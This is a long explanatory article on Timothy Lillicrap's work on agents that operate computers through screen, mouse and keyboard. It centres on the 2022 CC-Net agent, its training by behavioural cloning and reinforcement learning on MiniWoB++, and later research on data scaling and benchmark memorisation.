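# Timothy Lillicrap's work on agents that control computers like humans

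## The problem of teaching machines to use computers, and how Lillicrap came to it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or by touch on a phone. One program can control another directly only if someone has built an interface for that purpose, and many websites and desktop programs have none. An agent that could use the interface made for people could attempt most of what a person does at a desk.

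Timothy Lillicrap came to this problem from neuroscience and deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. According to *Timothy Lillicrap*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, he studied cognitive science and artificial intelligence as an undergraduate at Toronto, then earned a doctorate in systems neuroscience at Queen's University. He moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2012 and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2014. He researches machine learning for control and decision-making, and uses the same mathematics to understand how brains learn.

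His main contribution to computer use is a joint paper, *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022). It describes CC-Net, an agent that follows written instructions in a web browser with a mouse and keyboard and matches the average human score on 104 small tasks. Lillicrap was one of four people who conceived the project and one of four who wrote the manuscript, and he and Peter Humphreys were the corresponding authors. Other members of the ten-person team built the environment and ran the experiments.

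### Basic terms

Suppose someone asks an assistant to forward Bob's message to Alice. At every moment the assistant sees a screen and has to pick an action, such as moving the mouse, clicking or pressing a key. An artificial agent makes this choice using a policy, which takes in what the agent observes (here the inbox and the instruction) and assigns a probability to each possible action. A good policy puts most of the probability on clicking Bob's message and very little on clicking "Delete".

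A demonstration records what was on screen and each action a person took while doing the task. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the policy to predict those actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of −ln π(aₜ | o) over all recorded moments, where π(aₜ | o) is the probability the policy gives to the person's action aₜ at moment t, given the observations o up to that point. The sum reaches zero only if the policy gives every recorded action probability one, and it doesn't depend on whether the message reached Alice.

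In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions and receives a reward based on the outcome, say +1 if Alice gets the right message and −1 if not. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind paper that Lillicrap helped to lead, explained the well-known weakness of each method. After one mistake, a cloned policy lands on a screen that no demonstrator visited, and with no example to follow, it is likely to make another. In the worst case, the gap between its performance and the demonstrator's grows with the square of the task's length. RL can recover from mistakes, but it needs some successes to learn from. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get its first informative reward.

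The Document Object Model, or DOM, is the browser's text description of what a web page contains. It is a tree of elements, each with a tag (such as a button or a text box) and attributes such as its text or whether it has the cursor. In *DOM-Q-NET*, Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019) treated web navigation as choosing an element of this tree and, where necessary, changing its value. This makes the email task much simpler. An agent that reads the DOM finds the word "Bob" as text, so it doesn't have to recognise it in a picture. If the agent also acts on the DOM, it can click the "Forward" element without aiming a mouse at it.

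### MiniWoB++

Most of the early research used one set of tasks. Liu, Guu and colleagues released MiniWoB++, an extension of an earlier suite called MiniWoB, with their 2018 paper *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Each task is a web page of 160 by 210 pixels, with a written goal and a program that scores the result. Most tasks give a single reward at the end.

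In click-button, one of the easier tasks, the agent has to click a particular button. An agent that clicks at random will sometimes hit the right one, so RL has some reward to learn from.

The book-flight task is at the other end. Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) illustrated it in *Learning to Navigate the Web* with the instruction "Book a flight from WTK to LON on 21-Oct-2016". The agent has to enter the right airport codes for origin and destination and choose the date, in any order. The form accepts a submission only when all three fields are filled. The page then changes, and the agent has to find and book the cheapest flight. The task includes more than 700 airports, and Gur and colleagues counted over 14 million possible instructions, while Humphreys and colleagues put the number of permutations of the task at over 1.9 billion. Entering a wrong airport earns the same reward as doing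 nothing useful, so the agent learns nothing from almost all of its early attempts.

### From mouse and keyboard to the DOM, 2017 to 2019

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had posed the problem in nearly the form that DeepMind's team later returned to. Their agents used low-level mouse and keyboard commands and learned through both behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers wrote questions about real websites and demonstrated how to answer them, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on a fixed copy of each site. The project also produced the MiniWoB tasks.

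The results were weak. The team had 17 hours of human data, roughly ten minutes per task, and Humphreys and colleagues report that its purely cloned policies solved only 5% more tasks than a policy acting at random. In their comparison, the 2017 agent that combined behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning scored 0.62 on click-button and zero on book-flight. Shi and colleagues concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, an article in The Decoder, quotes that line and traces the computer-use part of OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent back to this project.

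The method could have been wrong for the problem, or 17 hours could have been too little data for it. The next three papers all focused on the method.

Liu and colleagues changed the actions first. Their agent could click on a DOM element or type a string from the goal into one, and nothing else. They then changed what demonstrations were for. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their system derived "workflows", outlines such as: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". A simple exploration policy picked an outline and acted at random within the limits of each step, which was enough to stumble on success some of the time. The successful attempts then served as training material for a separate neural network, which never copied the demonstrations directly. (The learning rule was a variant of one that Lillicrap had co-authored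 in 2016.)

With ten demonstrations per task, this method beat behavioral cloning combined with reinforcement learning by an average of 42 percentage points across eleven tasks, most of them difficult. Trained on so little data, the cloned agent pressed "Submit" before it had ticked all the boxes, probably because every demonstration contains a click on "Submit" but the boxes to tick differ between demonstrations. It also sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

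Another experiment in that paper, more important in hindsight, tested whether combined BC and RL improved with more demonstrations. On several of the hardest tasks, Liu and colleagues gave it 10, 100, 300 and then 1,000. Its scores rose with the number because overfitting became less severe, but even with 1,000 it did worse than their own method with ten. Nobody had tried much larger numbers, so a reader in 2018 could fairly have concluded that recording more demonstrations took a lot of effort for little gain. The 2022 team would collect about 23,000 per task on average.

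Gur and colleagues kept the DOM actions and addressed the sparse reward. In one of their curricula, a policy that had the answer filled in most of the form and left the agent to finish it, with this help gradually removed during training. They also rewarded partial progress, so entering the right date in a form with three fields raised the agent's measure of progress by a third. Without such aids, the agent learned to press the submit button immediately, since a quick failure was penalized less than a slow one. With the partial rewards and an added measure of word overlap between instruction and page, it reached 100% on a version of book-flight. However, that version kept only the first web form, so the agent never had to compare flights. The aids also require someone to supply the correct final state of the page, or a program that produces it, which is easy on a toy task and much harder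 on a live website.

Jia and colleagues trained their agents without demonstrations. A page with 60 elements and an 18-word instruction gives over 1,000 pairings of element and word. Their network scored the element, the word and the choice between clicking and typing separately, then added the scores, so computation grew with the sum of the options rather than their product. They also trained one agent on nine tasks at once. It needed about 63,000 frames to solve them all, compared with 127,000 for nine separate agents. This was an early sign that skills carry over from one web task to another.

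This work was real progress, but it depended on features specific to small web pages. Liu and colleagues had tested only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, the ones their two kinds of action could handle. Humphreys and colleagues later pointed out that many tasks require dragging, or clicking a particular spot in a drawing, which commands addressed to DOM elements cannot do. Such commands can also operate elements that are not visible on the screen. Outside the browser, there may be no compact DOM to act on.

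### The playroom agents

Lillicrap came to the problem through research set in a simulated house full of toys. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* introduced this 3D environment, the Playroom, in which two people, or a person and an agent, each control a virtual robot. One, the setter, sees a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looks around and types a specific request. The other, the solver, tries to carry it out. Lillicrap and Greg Wayne were the paper's two effort leads and its corresponding authors.

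In this setting, nobody can write a program that decides whether an arbitrary request has been met. People can judge, but they would soon tire of watching an untrained agent fail almost every time. The team therefore argued for starting with imitation, to produce an agent competent enough to be worth correcting. They recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction. The agent used the mouse to turn its head and the keyboard to walk, much as the human players did, so recorded human actions could serve directly as training targets.

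When people rated videos of the agents, the solver trained by cloning alone succeeded about 20% of the time and the full system 57%. The full system added side exercises, such as deciding whether an instruction and an image came from the same episode. It also added a second network that learned to tell human behaviour from the agent's, and rewarded the agent when it passed as human. In live sessions with people, the full agent succeeded 59% of the time, while raters judged human pairs successful in more than 90% of episodes. On automatically scored test tasks, each doubling of the data raised performance by about the same amount.

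Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, used a simpler training method and more data. Lillicrap and Wayne again led the effort. The new environment, the Playhouse, had several rooms. Episodes lasted five minutes, and the dataset came to 2.94 years of play. The team dropped the human-or-agent reward but kept behavioural cloning and training on matching language to vision. According to the abstract, the agent, MIA, succeeds in 75% of interactions with people who are not trying to trick it. The results section gives a more cautious figure of over 70%, which is 75% of the rate that people reach in the same role. The second version is probably more reliable.

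MIA could not handle a new verb without being taught it, but after about an hour of demonstrations of "clearing" a surface, it nearly reached its best performance on that task. More data and larger networks both raised the success rate people reported. The paper left learning from reward for later work.

### The argument for computer control

The 2022 project grew out of this work. Seven of its ten authors had contributed to one or both of the playroom papers, and the team built its experiments on the same infrastructure. Humphreys and colleagues open by attributing AI's recent advances in language, writing code and simulated worlds like the Playhouse to two ingredients. The first is "a rich, compositional output space that is congruent between machines and humans". For example, a language model writes in words, as people do, and MIA moved and spoke much as human players did. The second is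 a large supply of human data and human judgements.

People already operate computers with a keyboard and mouse, and an agent can use the same controls. Nearly everything involved is digital, so recording people and running many agents in parallel costs far less than it would with robots. MiniWoB++ also provided a reward that a program can compute, which the Playhouse had lacked, so the team could add RL to imitation without asking people to judge every attempt.

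The playroom papers give good evidence for the value of more data, since performance rose as the teams added it. But their agents always had roughly human controls, so the experiments cannot show how much those controls contributed. The case for human controls is more practical than experimental. A recording of someone dragging a file can directly train an agent that can drag, but it is close to useless for one that can only name DOM elements. The gap between 20% and 57% in the Playroom also suggests that imitation may need a second training signal.

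By this reasoning, the disappointing results of 2017 seemed to come more from a lack of data than from a flaw in the method. Humphreys and colleagues went back to combining BC and RL with mouse and keyboard control, and collected about 6,300 hours of demonstrations, compared with the 17 hours Shi and colleagues had.

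## How the agent sees, acts and learns

### The shared browser

CC-Net and the people who provided its demonstrations used Google Chrome in the same way. Humphreys and colleagues connected their software to an X11 server, the program that handles the screen, mouse and keyboard on many Linux machines. The server sends mouse and keyboard events from a person or the agent to Chrome and returns the current picture of the screen. When someone drags a slider, the recording contains a button press, some movements and a release, all of which the agent can also produce.

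The agent used mouse and keyboard actions instead of DOM actions, partly so that it could train directly on human recordings and partly because it needed to be able to drag. The team also expected mouse and keyboard skills to carry over better to programs without a compact DOM, though the paper offers this only as a hypothesis.

X11 makes dragging easier than it is in Selenium, the browser-scripting tool that came with MiniWoB++, and could also give agents access to the browser's tabs and address bar. The team wrote the whole system in C++ to keep delays short, since people steer a mouse badly when the cursor lags.

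Unlike people, CC-Net also received the DOM as text. The environment read the DOM through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a channel for inspecting and controlling the browser. CC-Net still had to act with the mouse and keyboard.

Letting crowdworkers and half-trained agents use a browser on company servers is a security risk. A malicious worker could exploit a flaw in Chrome to take over the machine running it, or use the browser to attack other machines on the network. An agent might do damage by accident. The team therefore ran Chrome inside Sandbox2, Google's tool for confining programs, which restricted the browser's view of the file system and blocked system calls (requests to the operating system) that could compromise the host. According to Google's *Sandbox2 Explained*, the sandbox terminates a process that breaks its rules, and an attacker who takes over a confined program faces the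 same limits as the program.

The team routed all network traffic through a proxy to control exactly what content the browser could reach. These measures protect the host and the network, but they wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong email on a site it has permission to use. Such a mistake matters far more on real sites than on toy pages.

MiniWoB++ pages run in real time, without pausing for the agent. The system recorded people at 30 steps a second, while CC-Net observed the page only about twice a second. Timing matters little in most of the tasks, so the mismatch caused problems in only a few.

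### From screenshot to action

At each step, CC-Net receives a screenshot of 165 by 220 pixels. Four standard ResNet convolutional blocks each halve the image's width and height, leaving a grid of 11 by 14 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers that describe a patch of the screen about 16 pixels across and some of its surroundings. The later layers treat each of the 154 cells as one token, or unit of input.

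The instruction and the DOM go through a separate small network. The agent receives the DOM as a list of elements, with details such as each element's text, its position and whether it has the cursor. CC-Net has a vocabulary of 370 words. A hash function, which turns any word into a number, assigns all other words to 1,000 shared slots, so the agent occasionally can't tell two unfamiliar words apart. A one-layer transformer condenses each string into a single vector of 512 numbers, the same size as an image token. Using only one vector limits how much detail the agent can keep from an instruction, but this matters less in MiniWoB++, which builds most of its instructions from templates, so they vary little.

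An 8-layer transformer combines the image and text vectors. In each layer, the vectors exchange information in proportions that depend on their contents. For example, the vector for a patch showing an empty text box could pick up the box's label from the DOM and the right airport code from the instruction. Two extra vectors, not tied to any patch or string, gather information from the rest. CC-Net combines their final values with an average of the other outputs and a record of its previous action.

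A single screenshot doesn't show which way an object is moving, or what the agent did ten steps ago. Two LSTM layers, which keep a memory and update it at every step, carry this information forward. In early tuning, two layers did better than one or none, but the team didn't check whether the extra parameters explained the difference.

CC-Net's design closely resembles that of MIA, the Playhouse agent described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. Both agents feed ResNet image features and text into a multimodal transformer and then a two-layer LSTM, and both divide mouse movements into 51 bins per dimension. CC-Net produces one action at a time, whereas MIA produced eight sets of movements for every observation. CC-Net also has no way of generating text comparable to MIA's ability to compose its own sentences.

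The policy first picks one of ten action types, and some of these need a further choice:

| Action type | Further choice |
| --- | --- |
| No action | None |
| Move mouse | Width bin, then height bin (51 of each) |
| Click, double click, press, release, wheel up, wheel down | None |
| Key press | One key, or a combination such as Ctrl+C |
| Emit text | One of the text strings that the environment supplies |

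A click lands wherever the cursor already is, so clicking on a new button takes two steps, a move and a click. A drag usually takes four: move, press, move, release.

The bins divide the screen into 2,601 rectangles of about 3 by 4 pixels. The policy picks the width bin first and takes it into account when picking the height bin. Suppose the top left and bottom right of the screen each have a suitable button. If the policy picked the bins independently, it could combine the left position of one button with the bottom position of the other, and the cursor would land on neither.

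Current systems use much the same actions. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for computer-use agents, offers clicks, drags, scrolling and key presses. It differs in that each click includes its own position, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the agent can type any text.

CC-Net's "emit text" action can only type strings, known as fields, that the environment has already extracted from the instruction. The *Observation Space* page of Farama Foundation's MiniWoB++ documentation gives the example "Click on the OK button", where the field "target" has the value "OK". To choose a field, CC-Net compares a vector computed from its current state with a vector for each field, then turns the match scores into probabilities.

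The conference slides by Humphreys and colleagues show an instruction to send Briney a reply with the text "Vitae vitae morbi id." Typing this takes 21 correct key presses, each chosen from about a hundred options, and a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the attempt. If the environment supplies the message as a field, the agent only has to choose one of a few strings. The fields also mark which words of the instruction matter, which saves the agent some reading.

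The team supplied the list of fields, as earlier MiniWoB++ studies had, because learning to write text from occasional rewards is hard. Ordinary websites have no such list, but an ablation showed that the agent could still do well without it.

### The demonstrations

The team paid 77 people by the hour to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 tasks. The recordings total about 6,300 hours, or roughly nine seconds per demonstration and 82 hours per person. Many of the tasks needed no practice, but others took some learning, such as one that requires typing commands into a Unix terminal, which most participants had never used.

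Cloning copies bad actions as readily as good ones, so the team dropped every episode with a final reward below 0.5, about 5% of the total. Even the imitation half of the training therefore made some use of the reward. The team kept successful episodes that included a detour or a corrected typo, which were probably useful because the agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

The team also cut steps in which people did nothing, up to ten in a row. At 30 steps a second, a nine-second demonstration has about 270 steps, and people do nothing in many of them while they read the instruction. A policy trained on every step could score well on prediction by mostly doing nothing. Cutting these steps made the agent's timing differ more from people's, but it gave the best results.

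About 2.2 million episodes went into the training set before filtering. The team kept the other 310,000 to check how well the policy predicted human actions it hadn't trained on. One agent learned all 104 tasks together. The team sampled evenly from the demonstrations without balancing the tasks, so tasks with more or longer recordings may have had slightly more influence.

Spending 6,300 hours collecting data is a lot of work for a set of toy tasks. Humphreys and colleagues argued that the data only had to be collected once, and that developing algorithms that need less of it could easily cost more. Their argument is convincing for a fixed set of tasks, but less so for the whole range of software people use, unless skills learned on one program carry over to the next.

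### Learning from people

The behavioural cloning loss is −ln π, where π is the probability of an action. One action can involve several choices, so π is the product of the probabilities of those choices.

Suppose a demonstrator moved the cursor to a text box, and the policy had assigned a probability of 0.8 to "move", 0.5 to the demonstrator's width bin and 0.4 to the height bin. The whole action has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the loss is −ln 0.16 ≈ 1.83. If training raises the probability of the height bin to 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.14.

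This loss treats the bins as unrelated categories, so the policy gets no credit for probability it puts on the bin next to the demonstrator's, even if both bins lie inside the same text box. Clicking in either bin would earn the same reward for completing the task, because both clicks work.

### Learning from reward

For reinforcement learning, the team used V-MPO, an algorithm that Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in *V-MPO* (2019). They had shown that it could train a single agent on 57 Atari games at once, so it was a reasonable choice for an agent that had to learn 104 tasks. Roughly, the agent attempts the tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

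The attempts come from a frozen copy of the policy, which CC-Net's training replaced after every 50 updates. A value network learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The advantage of an action is A = G − V, where V is this prediction and G is the return the agent obtained. If a recorded stretch ends before the episode does, the value network's prediction replaces the rest of the return. CC-Net's training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a third of its value.

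V-MPO then discards the half of the actions with the lowest advantages, a step that improved learning substantially in the experiments of Song and colleagues. It gives each remaining action i the weight

ψᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/η)

and trains the policy to reduce −Σ ψᵢ ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ). Apart from the weights, this is the behavioural cloning loss, applied to the agent's own better actions.

If four actions have advantages of 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.7, V-MPO discards the last two. With η = 0.5, the first gets a weight of about 0.73 and the second 0.27. The lower the temperature η, the more the weight concentrates on the very best actions. V-MPO adjusts η during training to keep a few actions from dominating too much.

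The algorithm also limits how far the policy can move from the frozen copy. It measures the change by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. CC-Net's limit was 0.1, averaged over the situations in a batch. When the divergence exceeds the limit, a penalty on it grows until the policy moves back. Without the limit, a few lucky attempts could overwrite much of what the policy has learned. When Song and colleagues removed the limit in a task where a simulated humanoid had to jump over gaps, the agent learned poorly.

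### Combining the two

CC-Net trained on both losses from the start, with equal weights:

L = 1.0 × L(BC) + 1.0 × L(V-MPO)

The first term uses the human recordings and the second uses the agent's own attempts. The two terms have equal weights, a simple choice that fits the paper's aim of showing that a plain method works. One term can still influence training more than the other, because the two losses can differ in size and both change during training.

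The obvious alternative is to clone first and switch to RL afterwards, often with a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy. Humphreys and colleagues had early evidence that cloning first might make learning more efficient, but they did not use it for the reported agent. Later that year, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) added such a penalty while continuing to train on human interactions. V-MPO's own limit only keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself, so many small steps can still lead far from human behaviour. In CC-Net, the cloning term pulls the policy back towards what people do.

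The book-flight task, with more than 1.9 billion permutations, shows why the agent needs this. If every attempt in a batch fails in much the same way, the value network learns to predict failure and all the advantages are close to zero. The weights are then nearly equal, and V-MPO trains the policy to repeat an arbitrary half of its useless actions.

As a rough illustration, suppose a booking takes twelve correct decisions and an untrained policy gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would succeed once in a trillion attempts. If imitation raises the chance of each correct decision to 0.6, the policy succeeds about once in 460 attempts. It would still score almost zero in a test, as the agent trained by cloning alone did on book-flight. But a long training run would include many successes, and V-MPO can give the actions in those attempts more weight.

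## What the experiments showed, and what they left untested

### Level with people on average

CC-Net and the human participants both averaged about 0.935 over the 104 tasks, where 1 is a perfect score. Most earlier papers covered only part of the suite, so Humphreys and colleagues compared CC-Net with a composite of the best published score on each of the 88 tasks that had one. CC-Net scored well above this composite, even when it included scores from agents that had relied on curricula or other aids.

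That is a demanding comparison, since no single earlier agent could do everything in the composite. Some of the largest gains came on tasks that earlier agents couldn't do at all. On read-table, for example, the best previous score was zero and CC-Net scored 0.97. CC-Net did worse than earlier agents on a few other tasks, such as social-media, where it scored 0.90 and two earlier agents had perfect scores.

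The average covers some very uneven results:

| Task | Humans | CC-Net | Behavioural cloning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| book-flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| moving-items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| simon-says | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| text-transform | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The agent trained by cloning alone, on 2.4 million human demonstrations, averaged roughly 0.3 across the suite. It did well on simple clicking tasks (0.95 on click-tab) but scored zero on filling in a login form (login-user), where the full agent scored 1.00. RL alone also fell far short. These results qualify the paper's central claim that a shortage of human demonstrations was the main limit on earlier agents. Shi and colleagues did have too few demonstrations in 2017, but having more would not have been enough without RL.

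CC-Net failed completely on two tasks. In simon-says, the agent has to repeat a random sequence of buttons shown on the page, but it looks at the screen only about twice a second, so it often misses at least one button. In the terminal task, it has to find and delete a file by typing commands, and the authors don't know why it fails. It can type, since text-transform requires it to copy a string one key at a time. Perhaps it never found a successful sequence of commands, which would leave RL with nothing to reinforce. But cloning alone also scored zero on book-flight, and the full agent still learned that task.

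Human participants failed badly on only one task, moving-items, which they rarely completed. Humphreys and colleagues attribute this to network lag between the participants and the browser. If they are right, the lag explains CC-Net's largest advantage over humans.

Averaging over 104 tasks nearly hides these differences. The two failed tasks lower CC-Net's average by about 0.015 relative to people's, and moving-items raises it by about 0.007. Small leads on easy tasks help make up the rest. When replying to an email, for instance, people averaged 0.91 and CC-Net 1.00. People make occasional mistakes on nearly every task, while CC-Net is close to perfect on most and fails at two. The paper's phrase "human-level mean performance" is accurate, but CC-Net doesn't reach human level on every task.

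### How far more demonstrations help

To see how much the demonstrations contributed, the team retrained the agent on smaller portions of them. With a thousandth of the data, about six hours, the agent quickly overfitted and did not do significantly better than with RL alone. Scores kept rising as the team added data, up to the full set. Shi and colleagues had 17 hours of demonstrations, near the bottom of this range, which is consistent with their weak results.

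The experiment may understate what a small dataset can do. To slow overfitting, the team multiplied the weight of the cloning loss by the square root of the fraction of the data used. With a thousandth of the data, this left about 3% of the normal weight. They suggested that cloning first and then penalising drift from the cloned policy might work better with little data, but they didn't test this.

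Language models soon did well with far fewer demonstrations. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022) fine-tuned models pretrained on ordinary text, and they completed 50% more MiniWoB tasks than the previous best supervised model with 192 times less data. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) only prompted a model, and of the agents in its comparison, only CC-Net scored higher. The prompted agent needed fewer than 100 demonstrations, according to *CAAP* (2024), a later paper on prompting, but its dependence on HTML limited the tasks it could attempt.

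The 2022 claim about data seems right for a network trained from scratch, which must learn even what "forward" means in an inbox. A pretrained model has already learned such things from other human data, so it needs far fewer recordings of people using computers.

CC-Net's scaling curve also doesn't show how well the agent handles unfamiliar software, because the team tested it on the same 104 tasks it trained on. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, measured performance on both familiar and unfamiliar software. Lillicrap was not an author, though three members of the group had worked with him on an earlier Android dataset. Over a year, 20 annotators recorded 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps. They described each task with a high-level goal ("Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am") and a low-level instruction for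 each step ("set the hours to 6").

The researchers then fine-tuned a language model, PaLM 2S, on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations and checked how often it chose the right next action. The model received a text list of the elements on the screen, but no screenshot. Some test tasks came from the same mix as the training data, while others involved apps, tasks or whole categories of app that the training data did not include.

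With all the training data, the model got 70.8% of steps right on familiar high-level tasks and between 57.4% and 59.6% on unfamiliar ones. The gap grew with the data, from about 6–7 points at 1,000 demonstrations to 11–13 points at 13,604. The model generalized better with low-level instructions, getting 83.2% of steps right on familiar tasks and about 77–78% on unfamiliar ones. This makes sense because "set the hours to 6" calls for much the same action in any clock app.

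Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so Li and colleagues extended the lines to estimate how many an agent would need:

| Target | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of steps right, low-level instructions | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of steps right, high-level instructions | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step, high-level tasks completed | 2 million | 150 million |

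The last row is demanding because errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, a five-step task succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Completing 95% of such tasks requires about 99% accuracy per step.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The largest training set had fewer than 14,000 demonstrations, so the estimate of 150 million extrapolates the trend by four orders of magnitude. The test also checks whether the model's choice matches a recorded action, so it penalises valid alternatives and gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) later found unclear tasks, steps with several valid actions and wrong answers in the dataset. If even 2% of the answers are wrong, an agent that always chooses a correct action cannot reach 99%, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

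The gap between familiar and unfamiliar software is more believable, since faulty answers should affect the scores on both to a similar degree. The comparison with CC-Net is also suggestive, because its 2.4 million demonstrations are close to the 2 million that Li and colleagues estimated for reliable work in a familiar domain. The 2022 team tested CC-Net only on that kind of work. But the two agents differ in many ways, including that CC-Net also learned from reward, and nobody has shown that the gap would stay as wide with reinforcement learning.

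People are also no longer the only source of training data. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), human demonstrations alone raised a pretrained agent's score only from 14.9 to 17.2. When the researchers added nine alternative actions per step, written by a stronger model, the score reached 36.0. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) used data from automatic exploration of interfaces. Performance again rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, up to 5 million samples, with no sign of levelling off, although a 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 61.5% to 65.0%. Both results support the 2022 paper's emphasis on scale more than its reliance on human recordings.

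### Transfer between tasks, and memorisation

The team also trained a separate agent on each task and compared these agents with the single agent that learned all 104. They plotted the score on each task against the number of frames spent on that task, then averaged the curves. With the same number of frames per task, the single agent did much better on average. Jia and colleagues had found the same with nine tasks.

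This is good evidence that practice on one task helps with another. The saving is in practice per task, since the shared agent got about a hundred times as much practice in total. Some of the help may come from near-duplicates, since ten of the 104 tasks are versions of one email inbox and several others come in easy, medium and hard forms.

The team held out no tasks, so the experiment didn't directly test how well the agent handles tasks it has never seen. They could, for example, have trained on 90 tasks and tested on the other 14. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) split MiniWoB++ this way, into 99 training tasks and 23 test tasks. Without such a test, the claim that a shared interface will help agents generalise across the range of human tasks remains what the 2022 paper called "a promising hint".

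Humphreys and colleagues argued that CC-Net had not memorised the suite, because the possible versions of the tasks vastly outnumber the demonstrations and details such as the cursor's starting position also vary. They added that an agent that had only memorised each task's outputs would probably gain nothing from training on the other tasks.

CC-Net can't have relied on the simplest form of memorization, storing the answers, because book-flight alone has over 1.9 billion versions. Some newer benchmarks are much more vulnerable to memorization. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs by a leading model on OSWorld, a set of 369 fixed desktop tasks, then replayed the clicks with a script that took no input from the screen. The script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which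 varies the content, styling and starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%.

In their assessment, MiniWoB++ falls in between. It varies the details of each task but doesn't systematically vary the look of the pages or the data around them, and it uses toy interfaces. CC-Net therefore couldn't have succeeded by replaying clicks, but it could have memorised where the date field always appears on the booking page, however many flights were possible.

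Tests that combine familiar tasks suggest how much this might matter. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) joined MiniWoB tasks into longer ones. The best fine-tuned model fell from 95.2% to 61.5%, and the best prompted one from 90.6% to 28.7%. When *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) increased the number of components from three to eight, two small language models fell from 85% to 19% and from 97% to 46%. The paper's method raised them to 61% and 88%, so the weakness can be reduced. These were language models, and CC-Net might have behaved differently, but it had learned from a much narrower range of data, so there is little reason to think it would have done better.

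### What the agent relied on

In the ablations, removing the DOM from the agent's input reduced performance by 75%. Removing the screenshot reduced it far less, even on tasks that involve shapes and lines drawn on a canvas. The team inspected the DOM and found that MiniWoB++ describes these drawings there, so the agent could identify the shapes without seeing them. In the text-transform task, which looks like a distorted-text puzzle, the string to copy is also in the DOM as plain text.

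An agent that uses a computer as people do would work mainly from the screen. CC-Net acted like a person but got most of its information from the DOM, which people never see. Its developers acknowledged that such a clean description won't be available for general computer control, and that the agent had to perform better from pixels alone. *CAAP* criticizes the reliance on the DOM more bluntly, and also objects to the 6,300 hours of human work the approach required.

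The results on actions were more favourable. Without the text strings that the environment normally supplied, the agent could still fill in forms by highlighting words in the instruction with the mouse and dragging them into the right box. It had learned this method from the demonstrations, and an agent limited to DOM commands could not have found it. Even without the supplied strings, the agent beat the earlier published results.

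The team also tried replacing mouse and keyboard actions with commands addressed to DOM elements, and the agent did worse. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since such commands can't handle every task. But the comparison also put the DOM agent at a disadvantage, because many of the recorded actions had no equivalent for it and the team hadn't tuned it for this setting. In a fairer test, they added DOM commands to the normal set of actions and saw no improvement. Mouse and keyboard actions were therefore enough for MiniWoB++, but the experiments don't show that they are better than well-designed DOM commands on tasks both can handle.

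In 2023, Peter Shaw and colleagues introduced Pix2Act, an agent that receives only screenshots and uses general mouse and keyboard actions. They started with a model pretrained on pixels, whereas CC-Net's vision network learned everything from the tasks themselves. According to *CAAP*, Pix2Act used 1.3 million demonstrations and succeeded more than 96% of the time on 58 tasks, outperforming human crowdworkers.

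*CAAP* also gives Pix2Act a score of 55.8% over 100 tasks, but that figure appears to count every task outside the 58 as a failure, so it reflects coverage more than skill. Because the task sets differ, Pix2Act's 96% on 58 tasks doesn't show that it beat CC-Net, which scored 0.935 on 104. *CAAP*'s own agent, a prompted language model that also works from images, solved 73 tasks with an average success rate of 94.5%, using fewer than 1,800 demonstrations. CC-Net probably depended on the DOM because it was trained from scratch, not because agents can't work from the screen.

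### Single runs and scripted goals

Training was expensive, so the team tuned the agent by hand after a limited number of experiments and ran each condition only once. Two RL runs with different random seeds can produce noticeably different policies. D'Oro and colleagues show that single scores reported without a proper measure of uncertainty can easily produce rankings that change when someone repeats the evaluation.

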